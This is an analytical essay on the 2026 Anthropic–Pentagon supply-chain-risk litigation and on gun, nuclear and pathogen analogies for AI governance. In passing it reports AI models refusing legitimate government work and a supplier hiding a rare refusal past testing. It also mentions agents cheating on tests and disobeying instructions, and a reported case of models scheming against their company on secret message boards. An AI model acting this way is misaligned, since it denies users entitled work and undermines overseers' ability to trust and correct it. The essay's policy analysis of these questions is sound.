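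Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She took "manipulate" to mean something deliberately deceptive, because the words around it include "sabotage" and "maliciously". At the hearing in May she had called the label "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

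Her warning is the best argument against the majority's reading. Many software companies limit what their products do, and that reading would let the Pentagon treat those limits as manipulation. As a safeguard, the law also requires the Secretary to find that no milder measure is reasonably available. But that safeguard is rather weak if, as Katsas allowed, Hegseth can make "a clean break" instead of examining each contractor's use of Claude. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points, although the legislative record suggests Congress had other threats in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates uncertainty for contractors.

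On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Three reversals don't show how often the court lets such rulings stand. The request was still pending on 20 November, and neither side had announced a settlement by early December. Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

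### Contract or speech?

The two courts disagreed most sharply about whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its opinions, which the First Amendment forbids. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Katsas's argument. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had given it a contract anyway. In January, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* called for safeguards on AI-powered weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted against Anthropic only when he turned down the clause, so Katsas concluded that it did so because of the refusal.

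Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the events of the same weeks. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In his memo, Michael gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk it posed had grown. The government also told Lin it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of the contract's terms. If it did fear this, accepting the clause would not have removed the fear.

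The timing can't settle this, because Amodei rejected the clause and criticised the Pentagon's position in the same public statement. Michael's memo is better evidence. It lists both the contract terms and the press coverage as reasons, so both probably mattered. The result depends heavily on who has to prove what. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. Lin found that speech was a substantial motive, and then required the government to prove that it would have done the same without that motive.

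Lin was also judging measures harsher than ending a contract. A failed negotiation is a good reason to end one, but it doesn't explain why a company that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to order this.

### What the judges did not decide

Both courts accepted that the Pentagon can buy its AI from someone else. Lin ruled that the Pentagon could not label Anthropic a potential saboteur under section 3252 for arguing in public. Katsas ruled that section 4713 let the Pentagon exclude a product that might not perform when needed. Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon, or whether the government may use AI to watch Americans on a large scale.

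Katsas also left it to the Secretary to balance the risks of a new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April, during the conflict with Iran, the same court had refused to suspend the label because it did not want judges managing how the military obtains AI in wartime. Such deference is normal in national security cases, so the Pentagon's victory is weak evidence that its view of safety is correct. Anthropic's victory in San Francisco is no stronger evidence for the company's view.

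### A refusal as a danger

The Pentagon's safety argument deserves to be taken seriously. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. If a warship's crew relies on a model to tell incoming missiles from airliners, and the model declines to answer because the question involves killing, the crew may die. Such a refusal fails the "always" half of the always/never rule. It also counts against the model on the minimal-hazard account if that account includes deaths that a working model would have prevented.

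How likely this is depends on what kind of control the supplier has. The D.C. Circuit and Lin describe several.

| Anthropic's means of control | Could it stop an operation under way? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training Claude to refuse some tasks | Yes, if Claude took an order for a forbidden task | It has refused government users more than once |
| Monitoring use as it happens | No | The national security version only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see |
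| Altering or switching off an installed model | It would, but Anthropic has no access | Undisputed before Lin |
| Training the next version differently | No, but it could affect later ones | The Pentagon tests each version first |
| Contract terms | Not by any technical means | Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude |

The only refusals Lin describes happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. These refusals show that a model can interfere with legitimate work, though a delayed query at a health agency is much less serious than a failure in battle.

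The two disputed limits were contract terms, which gave Anthropic no way to block an order. Removing them would not by itself have made an installed copy of Claude less likely to refuse an order, so the "all lawful uses" clause was a poor remedy for the failure Katsas described. Testing for unwanted refusals, or ordering a version trained to refuse less often, would have addressed that failure more directly.

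Katsas's worry about future versions is harder to answer, because tests can miss rare problems. If a new version wrongly refuses one military request in 1,000, a test with 3,000 varied requests has about a 95% chance of revealing the problem. But if someone has hidden a refusal that affects only one request in a million, the same test has about a 0.3% chance of finding it. The Pentagon therefore has to trust its supplier to some extent, as it would any other AI company, a point Lin made.

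Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the May hearing Katsas and Rao suggested the unpredictability of AI helped justify the label. But unpredictability also supports Anthropic's side, because if Claude might fail to fire when an officer orders it to, it might also fire when it shouldn't.

### Anthropic's two objections

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. This is an argument about reliable controlled use, since an army that sends a weapon to destroy a tank doesn't want it to hit a school bus.

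A model that mistakes one civilian vehicle in 10,000 for a military target would attack about five civilian vehicles if it examined 50,000 during a war and nobody checked its decisions. An officer who caught four out of five mistakes would reduce that to one. But officers are slow and make mistakes too. If a later model made fewer errors than officers did, the reliability argument would favour letting it decide. Anthropic would then need another reason to object, such as the danger of a ruler having an army that never refuses an order.

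Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance doesn't weaken as models improve. According to Reuters, the company opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. A system that tracked every protester in the country without error would be safe in the sense of reliable controlled use, but it would be worse for the protesters than a system that kept losing track of them. The objection therefore relies on the minimal-hazard sense of "safe".

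Amodei also made a reliability argument about surveillance, warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. And he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. Legislators had little reason to forbid reading a million people's public posts and matching them to location records when this took an enormous staff. Now that AI removes the need for that staff, a promise to stay within the law offers less protection.

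Anthropic did not apply the minimal-hazard account consistently, and it did not say that it would. It let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations, which are also meant to hurt people. It was generally willing to help the armed forces do harm, but it refused two uses.

### Does an arms maker choose the targets?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, similarly objected to a company "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This objection rests on a comparison with an ordinary arms maker, which has no say in where the military fires the missiles it sells.

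This is accurate for missiles, and the arrangement makes sense because officers, unlike the manufacturer's shareholders, know the situation and answer to an elected government. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no other evidence that Anthropic had wanted a role in operational decisions. If the company did propose such calls, it was a bad idea, because a crew with two minutes to stop a missile doesn't have time to call the company.

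But arms makers do influence how people use their products by choosing what to make and whom to sell it to, as Olin did when it stopped selling Black Talon bullets to the public. They also specify what a product is fit for. An aircraft manufacturer sets a maximum speed, and people don't regard this as interfering with military command. Amodei presented his limits as this kind of specification, writing that they came from knowing how the models behave and fail. The comparison is imperfect because a pilot can exceed the maximum speed in an emergency and accept the risk, whereas Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to promise to stay within its limits.

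Anthropic's objection to surveillance concerned the customer's purpose, so it isn't comparable to a maximum speed. Other companies have objected on similar grounds. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer restricted sales of some medicines to stop American states from using them in lawful executions. States could still look for another supplier or method, so it would be odd to describe Pfizer's refusal to take part as seizing control of the prisons.

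Weapons suppliers have even kept physical control of weapons after delivery. Coded locks on American nuclear bombs in Europe stopped allied pilots from using them without the President's permission. Nobody thought this made the bombs less safe. The supplier was a government, however, so the example supports supplier control in general but offers little support for control by a private company.

An AI developer also differs from a missile maker because it keeps producing new versions of something the customer already depends on. That makes the customer more vulnerable and the developer's responsibility harder to disclaim. In the Character.AI case, Judge Conway found a duty of care partly because the companies were in a position to control the risk. A supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" and can't see what its customer does has a stronger case that the customer alone is responsible.

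### Who is the authorised user?

The controlled-use account can't settle a dispute about who the authorised user is. The government considered itself the obvious authorised user. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Department of War. On that view, Claude malfunctions whenever it declines a lawful order.

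Anthropic could reply that it had authorised the Pentagon to use Claude for only some purposes, in a contract that the Pentagon's suppliers had accepted, just as someone who hires a van may drive it but not race it. The argument holds for property, but it gives a private company a say in war and civil liberties that no voter gave it. Anthropic's published rules raise the same difficulty, because they let Claude decline orders it finds seriously wrong.

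The strongest argument for the Pentagon's position is that elected officials should make these decisions, but that argument also supports leaving them to Congress. Under "all lawful uses", the Pentagon's lawyers would usually be the first to judge what was lawful, often in secret, and the people under surveillance might never find out. Congress could forbid the two uses that Anthropic objected to, or expressly allow them. Officers would then know the limits in advance, and companies would not have to set them.

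Until Congress acts, the power of a supplier's refusal depends on the buyer's alternatives. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. If that was true, Anthropic had no veto, since the Pentagon could give the work to one of them. Anthropic would come close to having a veto if every leading developer set the same limits, or if the military had built its systems so closely around Claude that it could not replace it in time. The Pentagon allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude. A buyer that kept a second model tested and ready could switch much faster, so a supplier's withdrawal would be mostly a commercial problem.

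## How far the comparison between guns and AI holds

The Pentagon's supporters compared Anthropic to an arms maker that wanted to choose the army's targets. Writers on civilian AI also compare it with weapons, especially guns. Some argue that gun bans disarm only the law-abiding, and conclude that governments should leave AI alone. Others conclude that AI companies should be held responsible for the harm they can foresee. Both groups start by observing that guns and AI can be dangerous, so that observation alone can't support either conclusion.

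### How an argument from analogy works

The philosopher Michael LaBossiere (2026), in *Are Cars Analogous to Guns?*, gives the usual form of the argument:

1. X and Y both have properties P, Q and R.
2. X also has property Z.
3. Therefore Y has property Z.

A comparison with guns can make a conclusion about AI likely, but not certain. How likely depends on how many properties guns and AI share, how relevant those properties are to the conclusion, and whether guns and AI also differ in relevant ways. The number of shared properties matters least. Guns and chatbots both have manufacturers, lobbyists and enthusiasts, but these similarities are irrelevant to whether people should need a licence to use them.

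LaBossiere's example is the argument that gun owners should need training and a licence, as drivers do, because guns and cars are both machines that can kill by accident or on purpose. One objection is that Americans have a right to own guns, whereas driving is a privilege, and restricting a right requires a stronger reason. Other critics accept the comparison but deny that it calls for new laws, because most rules about cars apply on public roads and some states already require a permit to carry a concealed gun in public. Gun-rights supporters also argue that if danger justifies severe limits on owning guns, it justifies severe limits on owning cars. They consider that conclusion absurd, though someone who wants public transport to replace private cars might disagree.

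LaBossiere doubts that a product's intended purpose matters, since deaths caused by cars are still deaths even though cars are made for transport. Purpose is irrelevant to how many people die, but it matters a great deal to rules about design, because airbags don't make a car worse at transport, while weaker bullets make a pistol less effective as a weapon. The same difference between products can therefore be irrelevant to one conclusion and decisive for another, so there is no general answer to whether AI is like a gun.

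An argument by analogy also depends on agreement about the familiar case. Almost everyone accepts that drivers need licences, but people disagree about whether gun control works. "Gun control fails, so AI control will fail" can therefore persuade only people who already believe that gun control fails. Research supports some gun laws and is inconclusive about others.

### What researchers do with the nuclear analogy

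*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Sophia Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history or theory. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works in English that mentioned AI together with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation". She excluded works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing agreements to particular uses of AI. The remaining works covered the early development of powerful technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

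Critics of the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons, including Klyman and Piliero in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024), object that AI has uses throughout the economy and that private companies lead its development. Hatz accepts these differences but finds three uses for the analogy that don't depend on close similarity.

Comparing AI with nuclear weapons can help researchers in three ways. First, they can borrow terms. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted "mutual assured destruction" into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to attack each other's AI infrastructure. Second, they can learn from past failures. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. One lesson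 for AI is that rivals won't accept an agreement that locks in one country's lead. Third, they can consider more ambitious policies. Because governments once seriously discussed the Baruch Plan, researchers can propose something equally drastic for AI without seeming naive.

Hatz's finding is convincing for analogies used to supply vocabulary or prompt imagination. Analogies used as warnings need more similarity. The Baruch Plan's failure, for example, is only relevant if today's governments would distrust a rival's lead as the Soviet Union did. Hatz does grant that all three uses need some common ground. Hatz chose works that made recommendations, so the review can show how researchers use the analogy, but not whether their recommendations are any good.

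Gun regulation also offers warnings, such as California's microstamping rule, which took effect when no manufacturer made a pistol that met it. Even if chatbots have little in common with pistols, a legislator who wants to require an untested safeguard in AI models can learn from that example.

### Do comparisons change people's minds?

*AI is Like…*, a review by Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 analogies for AI and describes cases in which the choice of analogy influenced internet policy. Experiments on the public have found smaller effects.

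*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports a March 2020 survey of 1,936 American adults. Some read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, some that it could end humanity, and others read both messages or neither. They then rated their support for developing AI, funding it and not banning it, on a scale from 0 to 4. Support averaged 2.59 after the hopeful message, 2.41 after the alarming one and 2.50 among those who read neither. Only the gap between the hopeful and alarming messages was statistically significant, and it was small.

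Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 815 Americans read longer texts about AI. Describing AI in human terms made little or no difference to their views. But 97 of them read articles about catastrophic risks, one of which suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, these readers were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, although the questions about testing differed before and after, which could explain part of the drop in confidence. They blamed users and developers for harm about as much as before. An alarming comparison may therefore make people more worried about AI without changing their views on who is responsible for harm.

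Legislators may be easier to sway. Schiff and Schiff (2024) found that stories about AI were as persuasive to US state legislators as expert information. None of these studies compared AI with guns. Americans' views on guns follow party lines closely, so comparing AI to guns could make people's views on AI more partisan, but that needs testing.

### How each side uses guns

In *AI Is A Gun, Not A Nuke* (2023), Dylan Dean argued that AI, like guns, is safest when many people have it. He thought nuclear weapons were safest in a few hands, because a rational government won't start a war that would destroy it too. Guns were different, he wrote, because another armed person is the best defence against a mass shooter, and a ban would leave guns only with the state or with criminals. He argued that someone facing a powerful AI needs an AI of their own, just as a defendant facing a prosecutor needs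 a lawyer. He therefore wanted more models that anyone can run, and no regulation.

Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind* objects to a campaign group's plan to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that is cleverer than people at everything, and to license advanced AI development. The article concedes that a huge data centre is as hard to hide as an illegal gun factory. But it argues that computing keeps getting cheaper, and that 3D-printed guns show that controlling the big manufacturers doesn't contain a technology for ever. Its author would accept other limits, such as keeping AI away from the controls of dams and power plants.

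Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar case without mentioning guns. In July 2026 he proposed basing safety on a "balance of power" and wrote that the defining question was who would have access to superintelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute replied, in an article that Open Forum reprinted as *Balance of terror*, that this was like giving 8.3 billion people "very big guns" and hoping the good ones would outshoot the bad.

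Supporters of liability use guns as an example of what to avoid. The British academic Martin Paul Eve (2026) complained on social media about a proposed AI safety standard that he took to mean not killing 50 people. He asked which other industry had such a low standard, then gave American guns as an example. He wants a named person at an AI company to face criminal liability if its product kills someone. Galbraith (2026), in *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine*, asks whether companies that warn of their models' risks should have to handle them. A company that has published such a warning would find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over harm to consumers by early September 2026, including 30 new ones over a school shooting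 in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

Each side's argument has a gap. A ban disarms some criminals as well as the law-abiding if it makes weapons more expensive and harder for criminals to get, and the size of this effect varies with the product. Gun makers, like AI companies, can foresee that criminals will misuse their products, yet American law mostly shields them from liability for crimes such as robbery. Anyone who wants AI companies to be liable for foreseeable misuse must therefore argue either that the law is wrong about guns or that AI is different.

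### Seven properties

The table gives rough answers for guns, AI and three other products.

| | Guns | Cars | Medicines | Pathogens | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Few | Transport | Treating illness | Mostly research | Very many |
| Can users copy it? | With some work | No | Rarely | Yes, it multiplies | Yes, if they have the weights |
| Can the maker see or stop its use? | No | Sometimes | Only by recall | No | Yes, unless others have the weights |
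| Worst harm from one user | Dozens of deaths | Dozens of deaths | Hundreds of deaths | Millions of deaths | Disputed, perhaps millions |
| Does it protect against other people's misuse? | Disputed | No | Sometimes | Only through research | Better in software than in biology |
| Special protection in the US Constitution? | Yes | No | No | No | Perhaps, as speech |
| Does it act without a command? | Only if faulty | Only if it drives itself | No | Yes | Sometimes |

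People use the same chatbot for many purposes, such as homework, tax returns and computer code. This weakens the case for restricting all AI as some countries restrict guns, because most of the uses lost would be harmless. It also weakens the defence that a product worked as intended when it helped a killer, because nobody sells chatbots to help people kill.

Model weights can be copied, so a single theft can supply anyone with suitable computers, whereas a stolen gun arms one person at a time. Suppose ten developers have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 5% chance a year of losing or publishing its weights. There is then about a 40% chance that at least one does so within a year. Removing half the guns from circulation might prevent many shootings, but guarding nine of the ten models perfectly would still leave a 5% chance each year that the dangerous ability becomes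 available to everyone.

Copying also weakens the gun-rights conclusion. Americans already own hundreds of millions of guns, so criminals would be well supplied when a ban took effect. A new AI model starts on its developer's computers, and no criminal has a copy until someone releases or steals it.

An AI company can monitor or withdraw a model it hosts, whereas a gun maker never learns who fires its pistols. Open Source Defense's *OSD 384*, a July 2026 post by a gun-rights group, notes that open access to Anthropic's Fable model disappeared for 20 days. Such control weakens the argument that makers are too remote from a crime to be responsible for it, which helped the gun companies in Mexico's lawsuit. The argument is somewhat stronger once a model's weights are public, although the developer still chose to publish them. Monitoring also reduces users' privacy, a loss that gun owners don't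 face.

Guns and AI may differ in how many people one attacker could kill. The deadliest shooting by one person in modern American history killed about 60 people. If AI could help someone make a new pandemic virus, the toll could be in the millions, and Dean's argument for wide distribution would be much weaker. Suppose one in ten million of Wroe's 8.3 billion people attempts such an attack, and defenders have a 99.9% chance of stopping each of these 830 attempts, independently of the others. There is still about a 56% chance that at least one succeeds. Stopping 99.9% of attempts would be disastrous against pandemics, even though it would make a country remarkably safe from gunmen. The comparison depends on how much models help attackers, which evaluators have to keep measuring.

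**Defence.** Dean's armed bystander has to be present with a gun to protect anyone. In computer security, one company that finds a flaw with AI can send the repair to every customer, including people who have never used AI. So even where AI is good for defence, everyone doesn't necessarily need the most powerful model. Giving defenders access a few months early might do more good. In biology, a recipe for a virus doesn't protect anyone from it, and vaccines take time to make. Wroe points out that Zuckerberg exempted biological threats from his balance-of-power strategy, and reasonably asks how reliable it can be against other threats if it needs that exception.

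In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that the Second Amendment protects a person's right to keep a handgun at home for self-defence. Open Source Defense argues that this amendment suits AI better than the First because it is based on the idea that many people should have dangerous technology. But the amendment protects "arms", which don't include ordinary software such as a program that fills in tax returns. If a court treated a very dangerous model as an arm, the government could argue that the 2008 ruling allows bans on "dangerous and unusual" weapons. Gun owners' constitutional protection is therefore a weak reason to leave AI unregulated.

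AI has a better claim under the First Amendment. The Washington Examiner's *Why Regulating AI Will be Difficult — or Even Impossible* mentions a federal appeals court ruling that software source code was protected speech. But the court later withdrew that opinion, and a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads as a message. A chatbot's answers look much more like speech, though Judge Conway wasn't ready to call them speech in the Character.AI case.

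Unlike a gun, an AI agent can act without a command. The investment firm a16z reassured readers that AI is "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". If so, a law-abiding owner's AI is no more dangerous than a law-abiding owner's gun. But AI agents have cheated on tests and disobeyed instructions, and the newsletter Platformer reported in 2026 that OpenAI's models had schemed against the company for months on secret message boards. Platformer criticised Zuckerberg for treating safety as a matter of who holds power and neglecting whether anyone can control the systems. This difference between guns and AI weakens the conclusion that AI is safe in the hands of good people, and the case for any policy that relies only on choosing the right users.

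### Cars, medicines and pathogens

Societies accept cars despite the deaths they cause, and have still made them safer through licences, crash standards and compulsory insurance. Self-driving cars are the closest comparison to AI agents, because regulators have to judge the machine as well as the person in it. The comparison fails on copying, because AI software can be downloaded millions of times, whereas each car has to be built.

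Drug makers generally have to show that a drug is safe and effective before they sell it. Hatz reports a similar proposal for AI called "affirmative safety", borrowed from nuclear regulation, which would require developers to show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance. But a drug trial tests one substance for particular illnesses, whereas a general-purpose model has too many uses to test one by one.

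Pathogens are a closer comparison than guns for the most dangerous AI that people fear, because they multiply, spread without anyone directing them and can kill millions. This supports controlling access to such AI before it escapes, as laboratories do with pathogens. But hardly anyone outside research needs a live virus, while many people use AI for ordinary tasks, so a rule that suits a smallpox sample would be absurd for a model that mostly corrects essays.

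### Licensing users

Requiring all users to prove they are fit to use AI, as gun and car licences do for guns and cars, would be a poor general rule because AI has such a wide range of uses. Suppose a billion people use chatbots and 50,000 of them need detailed help with dangerous viruses. Vetting the 50,000 is manageable, and many laboratories already vet staff who handle the most dangerous pathogens. Vetting the other 999,950,000 would mostly delay harmless uses such as homework. Prescriptions are a better model than gun licences because they restrict certain drugs while still letting anyone use a pharmacy.

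Licensing also depends on the test used to decide who gets access. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Interconnects' *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*. Nationality is easy to define, but this rule excludes an honest Canadian virologist and admits an American fraudster. Even a licence with a well-chosen test addresses only misuse, because an honest, well-trained user can still run an agent that misbehaves. It also works only while the developer controls access, since anyone with a downloaded copy of the model can ignore it.

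### Restricting the release of weights

The argument that gun bans disarm only the law-abiding is least convincing for AI before a model's first release, when criminals have no copies, but it is largely right afterwards. As of July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generating models were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*. No recall could reach all those copies, so any restriction has to come before release.

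Other developers may still publish a similar model. Wroe notes that China encourages the release of increasingly powerful models, so an American restriction might only delay their spread. Shooting News Weekly makes the same point about bans in general, writing that the question is how much time people have to prepare. A six-month delay is useful if software companies repair flaws during it, but less useful against a virus unless someone is already working on the vaccine.

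Defenders of open models compare them to open-source software, which volunteers inspect and improve. Lawfare observes that Meta's case relies heavily on this comparison. It supports the claim that outsiders will find bugs, but has little bearing on users who deliberately remove a model's safeguards. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warns that restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies, and prefers regulating risky applications. That approach suits hospitals and banks, which a regulator can inspect, but not a terrorist running a model on a laptop.

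These differences favour a narrow rule under which developers could publish most models but would have to withhold any that gave serious help with mass-casualty weapons. Someone other than the developer should check the tests. Meta moved partway towards this in August 2026, when it announced that it would resume publishing weights and promised that its independent board could approve the safety criteria and review whether releases met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

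### Requiring refusals

Guns have no real equivalent of a chatbot's refusal. A smart gun can identify its owner but can't detect whether he is about to commit murder, while a chatbot can often distinguish a question about cleaning a rifle from one about shooting up a school. Requiring chatbots to refuse dangerous requests therefore restricts people much less than a gun ban does, and the gun-rights case against bans applies only weakly to such a requirement. A refusal is more like a pharmacist turning down a suspicious prescription.

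However, a law requiring AI refusals is harder to defend constitutionally than one requiring trigger locks, because it limits what a company's product may tell an adult rather than regulating a mechanism. It would be easier to defend for nerve agent instructions than for advice on choosing a pistol. Gun owners already distrust the companies' own choices about what to refuse, and *Can AI Developers Be Trusted on 2A Rights?* (Miller, 2026) raises the possibility of political bias. A short public list of what the law forbids AI to help with would at least let gun owners see which refusals were legally required and which a company had added.

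Refusals also prevent little misuse once a model's weights are public, and they can hurt defenders. A hospital's security team may need the same demonstration of a software flaw that a thief wants, and if the model refuses both, the advantage goes to whichever can find the flaw without it. Exempting verified security teams would solve that problem but bring back licensing for a small group of users.
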